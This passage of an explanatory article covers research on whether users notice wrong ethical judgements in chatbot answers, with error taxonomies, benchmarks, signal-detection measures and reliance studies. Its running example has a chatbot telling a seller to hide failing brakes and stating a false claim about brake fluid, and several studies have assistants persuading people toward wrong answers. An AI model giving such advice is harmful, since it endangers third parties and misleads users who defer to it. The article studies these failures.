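# How users detect errors in AI-generated ethical and normative judgements

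## What counts as a normative error and how detection is measured

People put practical and moral questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask whether to report a colleague, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or what a careful nurse would have done. The replies contain normative judgements, which are statements about what someone ought to do, may do, has a right to, or should have taken care to do. Some of these judgements are wrong, and researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and philosophy have begun to study whether readers notice. Most experiments measure whether people follow advice. Fewer measure whether they can tell good advice from bad, which is harder because someone must first determine which advice is bad.

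Suppose a man is selling his car to a colleague. The brakes have failed twice in the past month, and he asks a chatbot whether he has to tell her. The chatbot replies that brake fluid lasts for the life of a car, so the cause must lie elsewhere, and that he has no obligation to mention the brakes because she hasn't asked about them.

The claim about brake fluid is a factual error, because brake fluid absorbs water and manufacturers set intervals for changing it. The claim about obligation is a normative error, meaning a normative judgement that is wrong by a stated standard, such as a law, a professional rule, expert consensus or logical consistency. The standard here is that a person who hands over a dangerous machine should warn whoever is going to use it, which hardly anybody disputes. The chatbot's advice to keep quiet would be just as bad if it corrected its claim about brake fluid.

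### Kinds of normative error

A reply to the seller could go wrong in at least six ways.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | The answer endorses the wrong course of action | Sell her the car and keep quiet about the brakes. |
| Invented or missed duty | The answer asserts an obligation that does not exist, or denies one that does | Invented: a private seller must give a one-year guarantee, in a country whose law has no such rule. Missed: he need not mention the brakes. |
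| Misattributed right | The answer gives a right to someone who does not hold it | She may return the car within 14 days for any reason. (EU law gives that right to consumers who buy at a distance from a trader, which he is not.) |
| Omitted consideration | The answer leaves out something that bears on the decision | The reply covers the price, the paperwork and the friendship, but not the danger to other people on the road. |
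| Wrong weighting | The answer gives a consideration far too much or too little weight | The reply mentions the danger but treats an awkward week at work as the graver matter. |
| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow from the reasons | She is free to have the car inspected, so he may tell her that the brakes are fine. |

A recommendation is the course of action an answer endorses, as distinct from the reasons it gives. Every kind of error in the table except the wrong recommendation can occur in an answer that recommends the right action. A chatbot that tells the seller to disclose the fault because his colleague could otherwise return the car within 14 days has given him the right recommendation but a false belief about her rights. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) separates verdicts from reasons when comparing models with people. In its questions about duty, annotators judge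 whether an excuse is reasonable and then classify the ground as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Two people can reject the same excuse on different grounds, and a score based only on verdicts would record them as agreeing.

The errors in reasoning correspond roughly to failures in skills that philosophers already distinguish. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features of a situation, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, combining the reasons into a judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Lay raters compared answers from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with answers from non-philosophers. On short ready-made moral stories, the models did at least as well as the people on all five skills. In new scenarios that buried the relevant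 features among irrelevant detail, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features. The study measured the quality of the answers and did not test whether users catch the errors. But users' own questions also contain irrelevant detail, so they can expect some answers to omit relevant features.

An omission need not mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, since it may be able to list the missing consideration when asked. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used rubrics that experts in moral philosophy had written for scoring answers to dilemmas. Each rubric listed points that a good answer must contain or avoid. When asked to write such lists, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, but their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 68% to 72%.

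### How a study can call a moral answer wrong

In an experiment on error detection, researchers must establish which replies are wrong before they can measure who noticed the errors. They have four main ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

Codified rules are the most definite standard. A statute, a professional code or a company policy can settle whether a given duty or right exists, and a reader can in principle look it up. But rules differ between countries, and they leave out much of what people ask chatbots about. Conduct that the law permits may also be wrong by the standard most people apply, such as a seller's silence about a fault.

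Researchers can instead use only cases where almost everybody agrees. They need no theory of ethics to mark "tell her the brakes are fine" as wrong. But agreement quickly becomes weaker evidence that a judgement is correct as fewer people share it. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with arithmetic, where a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

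Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the same distinction formally. Their moral value problem is to predict, for a question q, the distribution P(j | q, π) of judgements j that a population π would give. Their moral norm problem is to produce, for a question q and a normative theory T, a judgement j and a justification r that validly derives j from the principles of T and the morally relevant features of q. A model can solve either problem without solving the other. A survey in which 60% of people favour one option is good evidence about π but little evidence about whether any particular argument for that option is sound.

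Where several conclusions are defensible, experts can mark an answer down for poor reasoning without taking sides on the conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios. Its rubrics, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, have 23,018 criteria in total, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed every rubric. To check whether the rubrics favoured one side, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion in 30 of the dilemmas, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant.

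Rubrics depend on the choices of the people who write them. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human rubrics in *MoReBench* broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting them to comply raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. In a sample of 100 cases, considerations found only in model-written rubrics also outnumbered those found only in human rubrics by 2.26 to 1. That count relied partly on a language model as judge, and a longer list does not make a better argument. Still, an answer that misses a rubric point may reflect a reasonable choice about what to include, and one with a full score may omit relevant considerations.

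The remaining method checks whether a model's judgements are consistent, so it doesn't require a known correct answer. If a model tells one seller to disclose a fault and another to keep quiet, and the cases don't differ in any morally relevant way, at least one of the answers is wrong. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea by testing whether a model identifies substantially the same moral features in two prompts with the same morally relevant structure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise proposes measuring structural conditions before anyone chooses whose values the model should follow. The method cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, and it still requires a normative judgement that the two cases are equivalent.

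### The objection from disagreement

Reasonable people disagree about ethics, and some philosophers conclude that ethical questions have no correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethical behaviour is impossible. They point out that a benchmark compares outputs with a ground truth, and that researchers have often taken theirs from moral dilemmas, which philosophers designed to have no right answer. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes in a way that kills one. A utilitarian recommends intervening, whether that means pulling a switch or pushing someone off a footbridge, while a follower of Kant forbids at least the push.

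Polling the public does not show which moral judgements are true, because surveys measure what people say they would do, and inferring from this what anyone ought to do is a fallacy. Philosophers also dispute whether moral facts exist. Emotivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if moral facts exist, no test set could cover the rare situations in which a system might do the most harm. They recommend that researchers talk about values and specify whose values they mean.

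The objection is sound against anyone who claims to have measured ethical correctness as such. It is much weaker against the idea of an error by a stated standard, which already specifies whose standard is in use. It doesn't affect claims about codified duties and rights, since an error theorist can check the 14-day rule as well as anybody. Nor does it affect invalid inferences, since an argument can be invalid whether or not its premises are true, although Kierans and colleagues warn that researchers still lack shared datasets that set out what each ethical theory endorses and what counts as applying it correctly. Inconsistency also still counts as an error wherever people accept that the two cases match.

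Omissions are moderately difficult to establish as errors. Utilitarians, Kantians and most people with no theory would agree that danger to other road users bears on the sale, even if they disagree about how much it counts. Wrong weightings and wrong recommendations in hard cases are the most difficult to establish. When informed people disagree about whether to move an unwilling parent into a care home, an experimenter cannot justifiably record acceptance of either answer as a mistake. The seller's case is easier because no serious ethical view ranks a week's embarrassment above a crash. A study that counts wrong weightings as errors therefore has to show that its cases are easy ones.

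### Trust, persuasion and detection

Researchers who have an answer key can measure detection, which is whether a person marks wrong answers as wrong and does not mark right ones as wrong. They can also measure trust or persuasion. A trust rating records people's reported attitude to a system. A measure of persuasion records whether they change their minds, for instance as the share of decisions they revise after seeing advice. A person can score high on either of these while accepting every wrong answer along with the right ones.

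Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured trust, agreement and error detection together. They had 800 participants each read one verdict on an illustrated moral scenario, with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Some of the reasoning was clean. The rest contained a planted error, which is a mistake that experimenters insert deliberately so that they know what there is to find. The planted errors were omissions, contradictions or invented details. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

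Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). Error reports correlated negatively with both, at −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. Some loss of trust is appropriate when a reader has found a mistake. More importantly, the link between error reports and trust was weak, so trust ratings were a poor guide to whether readers had spotted a flaw, though a good one to whether they agreed with the verdict.

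Researchers usually call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to calculate it. The simplest method considers only final decisions, so a person who already held the correct view and then read matching advice is counted as relying appropriately, even though they did not rely on the advice.

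A stricter approach therefore records a first decision before the advice appears. It then measures how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right rejected incorrect advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded a first decision, though most of them recruited novices. Neither approach measures people's reasons, so someone who defers, accepting good advice merely because a chatbot gave it, still gets a full score.

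### Sensitivity and criterion

A person can reject many wrong answers simply by rejecting many answers. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people pick out signals among noise, separates this habit from real discernment. A hit is rejecting a wrong answer, and a false alarm is rejecting a right one. From the two rates researchers calculate sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

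c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, and it is zero for someone who rejects both equally often. The criterion, c, describes how readily a person rejects answers, whether right or wrong. Because of the minus sign in the formula, a higher c means the person rejects less.

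A suspicious reader might reject 84% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, while an easygoing reader might reject 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. The suspicious reader catches more errors, but both have a d′ of about 1. They differ only in c, which is −0.5 for the suspicious reader and 0.5 for the easygoing one.

An experiment that counts only the errors people catch would rank the most suspicious reader first. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, about tests of how well job candidates check AI-assisted work. They say such tests should also contain true and surprising statements that the candidate ought to leave alone. For small samples, they recommend adding one half to the count of hits and one to the number of errors, because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1. A reader who catches four errors out of four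 then gets a rate of 4.5/5, or 0.90.

False alarms matter in the moral domain too. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, 15.5% of participants who read clean reasoning reported an error. The rate was 39.4% among those whose text had a planted omission and 69.0% among those whose text had a planted contradiction. Given the false-alarm rate, these rates give a d′ of about 0.75 for omissions and 1.51 for contradictions.

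An experiment on used cars shows how much the usual measures can mislead. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who were not professional dealers to judge whether the asking price in a used-car listing was reasonable or too high. The task has no moral content, but its arithmetic is useful here. GPT-5.1 supplied the advice, three automotive experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers selected listings so that exactly 75% of the advice was correct. One group of 60 saw only the model's overall verdict. Another group of 60 also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, with an explanation for each verdict.

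| Interface | Wrong advice overridden (hits) | Correct advice followed | Correct advice overridden (false alarms) | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 43.8% | 67.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts with explanations | 35.4% | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues preregistered the share of correct final decisions as their measure of appropriate reliance, and it was five percentage points higher with the richer interface. Values of d′ and c calculated from their published rates suggest that most of this gain came from a shift in the criterion. The criterion (c) rose by a quarter of a unit, meaning that people overrode the advice less often whether or not it was right, while sensitivity (d′) hardly differed. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.31 and only the criterion had moved, correct decisions would still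 have risen by about four points. The remaining difference in d′ is too small to support a conclusion, given that the rates pool 60 people per group. Mishra and colleagues also concluded, using other statistics, that the additions made people follow the advice more but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

Much of the shift came from listings on which the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed. The researchers designed the study so that agreeing verdicts were right no more often than conflicting ones, but people still took agreement as confirmation. When they could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice more often (80.0% versus 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%).

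Both groups would have done better by accepting everything, which would have made them right 75% of the time with a sensitivity of zero. Signal detection theory explains why. A person should reject an answer only when the evidence against it is strong enough, and Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the threshold:

threshold = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

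With three right answers for every wrong one and equal stakes, the threshold is 3, meaning that users should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least three times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. People whose sensitivity is only 0.31 almost never have evidence that strong, so they should accept almost every answer. Unequal stakes can reverse this conclusion. If catching or missing an error matters three times as much as accepting or rejecting a right answer, the threshold falls to 1, and it should fall further for advice about failing brakes. Whether a low readiness to reject is good or bad therefore depends on how often the adviser errs and how much harm an error does.

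A shift in criterion can also go unnoticed because accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in the UK decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some of them received advice generated by GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups that received a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked without AI. A group that received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the people without AI. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same criterion, so their knowledge did not protect them from the shift. A hit in this experiment means finding a theme, so its values of c are not comparable with those in the car study.

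Applying the formulas to normative errors also requires choosing a standard, which determines which rejections count as hits. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend signal detection from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones and conclude that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's AI law, takes up their example of a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who approves this result has missed an error if the rule requires at least 80%, but has correctly accepted a fair outcome if it requires 70%. The legal analysis leaves open whether a reviewer at the company that uses the system is bound by the standard of the company that built it. Until that is settled, the approval can't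 be classified as a miss or a correct acceptance.

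## How checking a moral claim differs from checking a factual one

In one reply, the chatbot falsely told the man selling his car that brake fluid lasts for the life of a car and that he need not mention the failing brakes. To catch either error, he has to notice something odd, find a standard, compare the claim with it and decide what to believe.

The error about brake fluid may be harder to notice, because it sounds like any other sentence about maintenance to someone who knows little about cars. The advice to keep quiet about a danger conflicts with something most people learned as children, but the seller may have been hoping for that advice, which would give him a reason not to dwell on it.

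Checking a moral claim differs most from checking a factual one when users look for a standard to check it against. An owner's manual gives the interval for changing a fluid, and users can rely on it without knowing the reason for it. Statutes and professional codes also set out some duties, though medical and legal answers have their own difficulties. For most moral questions, users have only their own convictions. They can consult these quickly, but their convictions may be mistaken, or they may not have made up their minds.

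Comparing a moral claim with a standard is also less mechanical. For brake fluid, "every two years" plainly contradicts "for the life of the car". But a conviction such as "warn people about danger" is general, so the seller must work out whether it still applies when the buyer is an adult who could have asked. He must then decide whether to trust the chatbot. He can safely side with the manual over the chatbot about brake fluid, but if the chatbot disagrees with his conscience, he knows only that at least one of them is wrong.

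Users can still check part of many moral claims by looking things up. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of Sarah McGrath's book of the same name, draws on T. M. Scanlon's distinction between pure normative claims, which neither make nor presuppose claims about natural facts, and mixed ones, which do. A mechanic could refute the mixed claim "He need not mention the brakes, because the fault is harmless." But "Danger to others is a reason to warn them" is a pure claim, so inspecting the car could neither confirm nor refute it.

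### Convictions as a standard

Many philosophers recommend that people start from their considered moral judgements and adjust them until they fit together. But in an example from McGrath's book, someone who starts from the judgement that we must occasionally kill at random could follow this procedure perfectly and still end up with unjustified views. The claim that slavery is unjust now seems obvious to many people, but McGrath points out that it would have seemed obviously false to countless people in the past who understood it perfectly well. Probably few people who understood 1 + 1 = 2 ever thought it false.

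Phillips replies that slavery is the wrong kind of example. Better candidates for self-evident moral claims are claims about single reasons against an action, such as that it would break a promise or cause pain. It is harder to argue that these claims seemed false to most people until recently. If this is right, readers should be able to rely on their convictions more to notice that an answer has left out a danger than to judge whether it has weighed the danger correctly.

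McGrath also argues that observation can count against a moral belief. Someone who believes a practice is seriously wrong may reasonably become less sure after discovering that a person they consider thoroughly decent does it regularly. Phillips finds the argument persuasive, but notes that the observation counts against the belief only if one assumes the person is decent. That assumption is itself a moral judgement, so this kind of check is available only to people who can already judge character fairly well.

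### The credentials problem

People who can't check a claim can sometimes test the expertise of the person who made it. Nguyen explains in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* why this works so often in ordinary life. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Passengers can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and its licences. The public can't test particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and their reactors work.

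Morality seems to lack direct tests. Good moral judgement produces good recommendations, but a person with poor judgement would not recognise them as good. Indirect tests also seem to be missing, because no other field with visible successes seems to depend on the results of ethics. Nguyen calls such a domain a cognitive island, where a person must already have expertise to evaluate the experts.

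In 2007, the philosopher Michael Cholbi set out what is now called the credentials problem. People who need a moral expert do not know enough about morality to tell one from an impostor, and anyone who does know enough has no need of one. Moral experts may therefore exist without being of any use to the people who need them. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) defines experts as people whose testimony others ought to trust. A non-expert who defers to an expert relies on that person's competence instead of evaluating the evidence. Moral knowledge alone does not make someone an expert in this sense, because others also need good grounds for trusting what that person tells them.

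McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, develops a related puzzle for those who believe in moral facts. If such facts exist and some people know more of them than others, deferring to those people should be as ordinary as deferring to a mechanic. Yet it strikes many people as suspicious. The credentials problem offers one explanation, since it is unwise to defer to someone whose competence you can't assess. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues for another, that moral deference usually resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than you are, which is suspicious on any subject.

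The best reply to Cholbi's argument is that hardly anybody is a complete novice. Cholbi grants in the later paper that basic moral knowledge is widespread, and that few people are unaware of the presumptions against deceiving or harming others. Someone who knows this much can test an adviser with easy questions and dismiss one who gets them wrong. Nguyen also thinks that a person with a moderately reliable moral sense may be able to choose a good adviser. A member of the Ku Klux Klan, however, will probably choose a bad one and become worse. Moral advisers can therefore improve roughly sound judgement, but they cannot be relied on to correct unsound judgement. In what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, flawed judgement leads people to flawed advisers, who reinforce the flaws, even when everyone involved is sincere and hard-working.

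The reply succeeds against the claim that moral advice is useless, but chatbot users still face a practical difficulty. The seller could rule out the worst advisers by asking whether he may sell a car with no brakes, but a correct "no" would be little evidence that an adviser is reliable on the harder questions he wants help with. A mechanic's success with routine repairs is also an imperfect guide to unusual faults, but the customer soon finds out whether an unusual repair has worked. Moral advice often produces no such result. If the seller keeps quiet and nothing happens, he may conclude that the advice was good, when his colleague was merely lucky.

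### Wrong factual advice with and without feedback

An experiment on factual advice gives a partial idea of how much that missing result matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had university students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an assistant. In the first experiment the assistant was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and it was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Over the first four discussions it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The main measure was persuasion, meaning whether the student adopted the assistant's answer.

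The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each discussion. The 128 in the second did not.

| Assistant's record over four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third, randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had discussions with it and received feedback, 67% gave up the right answer if the assistant had been right every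 time before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People can use an adviser's record when somebody tells them how the advice turned out. Jones and colleagues observe that such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, and that some questions, including interpersonal ones, may never be decisively resolved. Their results suggest that the credentials problem is worse in practice than in theory, because even in physics, where anyone could have verified an adviser's record, people who never saw the answers could not use it.

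The students without feedback may still have noticed some errors. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant had been incorrect, they gave the one that was always wrong a 4.0 and the one that was always right a 3.0, yet they adopted the two assistants' answers equally often. Perhaps their doubts were too weak to act on. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the students may have based these ratings on how often they had ended up agreeing with the assistant.

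The experiment also provides some evidence on detection. On the first question, before the assistant had a track record, students were confident of their own answers. When the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it was right and 57% if it was wrong, pooling the first two experiments. So 43% of these students rejected a wrong answer (the hit rate) and 16% rejected a right one (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.8. On the fifth question of the first experiment, where students' initial confidence averaged only 21%, the assistant persuaded 76% when right and 82% when wrong. This gives a d′ of about −0.2, but the difference between the two persuasion rates was not significant.

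A strong prior belief can't explain the better result by itself, because the assistant contradicted confident students both when it was right and when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that students knew less about the questions they were unsure about, and so had less to test the assistant's arguments against. It would be useful to know whether moral convictions bring the same advantage, since a person can be certain that something is wrong without knowing much that would help them evaluate a counterargument.

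### When people have no view of their own

An undecided reader can also decline to judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option, with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

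In the first experiment, people without access to the model withheld an answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next experiment also asked for confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake. Across the conditions without money, people with access to the model were right on 9.2% of questions and people without it on 27.5%. Some people with access must therefore have given up answers that would have been correct, so the model did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

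Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and they saw a reminder before every question. Those with access to the model then withheld an answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but those without access did so 41% of the time under the same terms. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested.

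These experiments measured whether people answered and whether they were right. They did not measure how well people tell good advice from bad, since almost none of the advice was good. Marcoccia and colleagues also caution that people might behave differently with a model that is usually correct. They expect the effect to extend to other subjects because they think it depends on having a fluent answer available, not on the topic. If so, moral questions are worrying, because someone undecided about a duty can't settle the matter the way they could rewatch a film. They may have no better option than to stay undecided while they think, and a chatbot's answer could end that thinking early.

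### Comparing moral and factual tasks

Research on conformity offers the most direct comparison of moral judgements with factual questions. *The Type of Task Matters* reports an experiment in which 245 participants completed six kinds of task: moral judgements, opinion formation, knowledge questions, abstract reasoning, dot counting and aesthetic judgements. With each task they saw responses that supposedly came from an AI system or from people. Participants conformed more to the AI responses when counting dots and on certain knowledge questions, and more to the human responses on moral judgements, opinions and aesthetics. Neither how objective they considered a task nor their previous use of generative AI consistently predicted which responses they followed.

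The preference for human moral advice is too uncertain to show that people are more alert to an AI system's moral mistakes than to its factual ones. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that language models and human advisers were equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, showed 354 adults in South Korea identical opinions attributed either to well-known AI services or to ordinary people. Participants conformed less on subjective tasks, such as describing a stranger's personality, than on objective ones, such as counting shapes, but the difference between AI and human sources did not vary significantly with the type of task. This weakens the general explanation that people discount AI more on subjective tasks, but it does not contradict the result for moral judgements, because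 none of the subjective tasks was a moral one.

A more basic problem is that conformity is not the opposite of error detection. Lee and colleagues' formula makes this easy to see:

conformity = (|Pre − M| − |Post − M|) / (|Pre − M| + |Post − M|)

*Pre* is a person's first answer, *Post* is the revised answer, and *M* is the average of the opinions they see in between. If someone starts at 4, sees opinions averaging 7.5 and moves to 6, the score is (3.5 − 1.5) / (3.5 + 1.5), or 0.4. The formula does not include the correct answer, so the score is 0.4 whether the person moved towards the truth or away from it.

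People also conform for reasons unrelated to what they have noticed. Psychologists distinguish conforming because others are probably right from conforming to gain acceptance or avoid awkwardness. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites a classic result in which people facing a unanimous group gave its wrong answer on 37% of trials, even though the right answer was plain to see. People can conform to machines in a similar way. *Turning off your better judgment* reports four studies with 1,445 online workers, in which substantial shares followed wrong AI recommendations on simple image-sorting tasks that they could do perfectly by themselves. This was partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI, and they conformed less when they believed their decisions had a large effect in real life. Since they could find the right answers on their own, counting how often they followed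 wrong recommendations would understate their ability to detect errors.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 participants in Russia respond to variations on the trolley problem. Some first heard answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI system, but a member of the research team was playing recorded messages and no model was involved. The answers to 12 of the 18 dilemmas went against moral norms that the researchers considered generally accepted. Participants conformed more when the supposed AI gave a sentence or two of philosophical justification than when it gave a bare answer. The study measured agreement, and agreeing with an unpopular answer to a trolley problem is not clearly a mistake, since thoughtful people defend both sides.

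### Detecting the source instead of the error

In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions, "detection" has yet another meaning, which is identifying whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The researchers collected justifications for choices in 60 scenarios, some moral and some not, from people and from two models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, now several generations old. A separate group of 230 participants then guessed the source of each justification, with a small bonus for every correct guess, and indicated whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the newer model, they did better on moral scenarios than on non-moral ones.

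Participants relied on length, typing mistakes and the use of "I" to identify machine-written answers, so their accuracy does not show that people detect moral errors better than factual ones. They also tended to attribute answers containing the word "appropriate" to a machine. When the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add typing mistakes, accuracy fell below 60%. Such cues may help a reader recognise a machine's answer, but they don't help the reader judge whether the seller should mention his brakes.

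Agreement followed a different pattern. Participants agreed more with human answers in non-moral scenarios, but more with the models' answers in "personal" moral dilemmas, such as the footbridge version of the trolley problem, though this second preference was not significant for the older model alone. Overall, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of the actual source. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. However, participants chose the labels themselves, so they may also have attributed answers they disliked to a machine. On either reading, agreement depended on something other than whether the answer was right, and the study had no answer key for these dilemmas to show which answers were right.

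### An experiment that would settle the comparison

To compare the two kinds of checking, a study would need to show the same participants planted factual and normative errors of matched difficulty. None of these studies did that, and possibly no published experiment has. Park and colleagues planted errors in moral reasoning but included no comparable factual errors.

A suitable experiment could use practical questions like the seller's, each with an answer containing one factual claim and one normative claim. Each answer would have three versions: one correct, one with a factual error and one with a normative error. Participants would read only one version of each answer but see all three kinds across the experiment. They would mark any claim they thought was wrong, then say whether they would follow the recommendation, so that someone who noticed the error but followed the recommendation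 anyway would not be counted as having missed it. The normative errors would have to contradict a written rule or a norm that hardly anyone disputes.

The hardest part of comparing how people detect factual and normative errors is matching the errors. A separate group could judge each claim by itself, without a chatbot, and the researchers could then pair factual and normative errors that the same share of people recognise as false. They would also need to match the claims' length and how confidently the answers state them. This would show whether a chatbot's answer interferes more with people's moral knowledge than with their factual knowledge. It would not show which kind of error people miss more often in everyday use, because that also depends on how obvious models' actual errors are.

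Two additions would test the explanations given above. Researchers could let half of the participants search the web, which should help more with facts if the two kinds of claim differ because facts can be looked up. They could also ask all participants for their own views on the same claims a week earlier, with a confidence rating and an "undecided" option, and then compare people who had a conviction to check against with people who had none.

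The correct claims matter as much as the errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the results were these:

| Type of claim | Wrong claims marked wrong | Right claims marked wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Normative | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Participants could miss far more of the normative errors and still be just as good at telling right claims from wrong ones, if they were more reluctant to call a moral claim wrong. In that case, encouraging them to object more readily might be enough to help. But if they had marked 15% of the correct normative claims as wrong, d′, which measures how well they tell right claims from wrong ones, would be only 1.04 for normative claims, and encouraging them to object would mostly produce more false alarms.

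## Whether people follow the reasons or the recommendation

A chatbot's answer to a moral question usually contains a recommendation and reasons for it. Readers may accept the recommendation because they find the reasons convincing, or they may defer, accepting it simply because the chatbot made it.

Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a physicist and a friend. Someone who learns from a physicist that matter has more than four phases usually believes it because the physicist seems to know the subject. A friend who advises against buying a downhill mountain bike has no comparable authority. But if the friend points out that the bike is only for a flat five-mile ride to work, the buyer can see without trusting anybody that it would be slow and uncomfortable. People can also change their minds partly because of the reasons and partly because of who gave them.

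Deference is often sensible, since nobody can check everything. But readers who don't weigh the reasons can't find flaws in them. They may still reject a recommendation that conflicts with their own convictions, but they will miss a false reason, such as the 14-day right of return in the car seller's case, when they already favour the recommendation it supports. If they have no convictions on the question, they also have nothing to test the recommendation against.

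People may change their answers because they defer to the adviser or because they find the reasons convincing, so counting changes can't show which happened. Experimenters have to vary the adviser and the reasons independently. If people defer to advisers they think well of, a more highly regarded adviser should have more influence, and if they weigh the reasons, better reasons should.

### The laptop experiments

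Landes and colleagues did this in three experiments with participants in the UK, using advice from the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three measured persuasion. The dilemmas had no designated correct answers, so the results do not directly show how well people tell good advice from bad.

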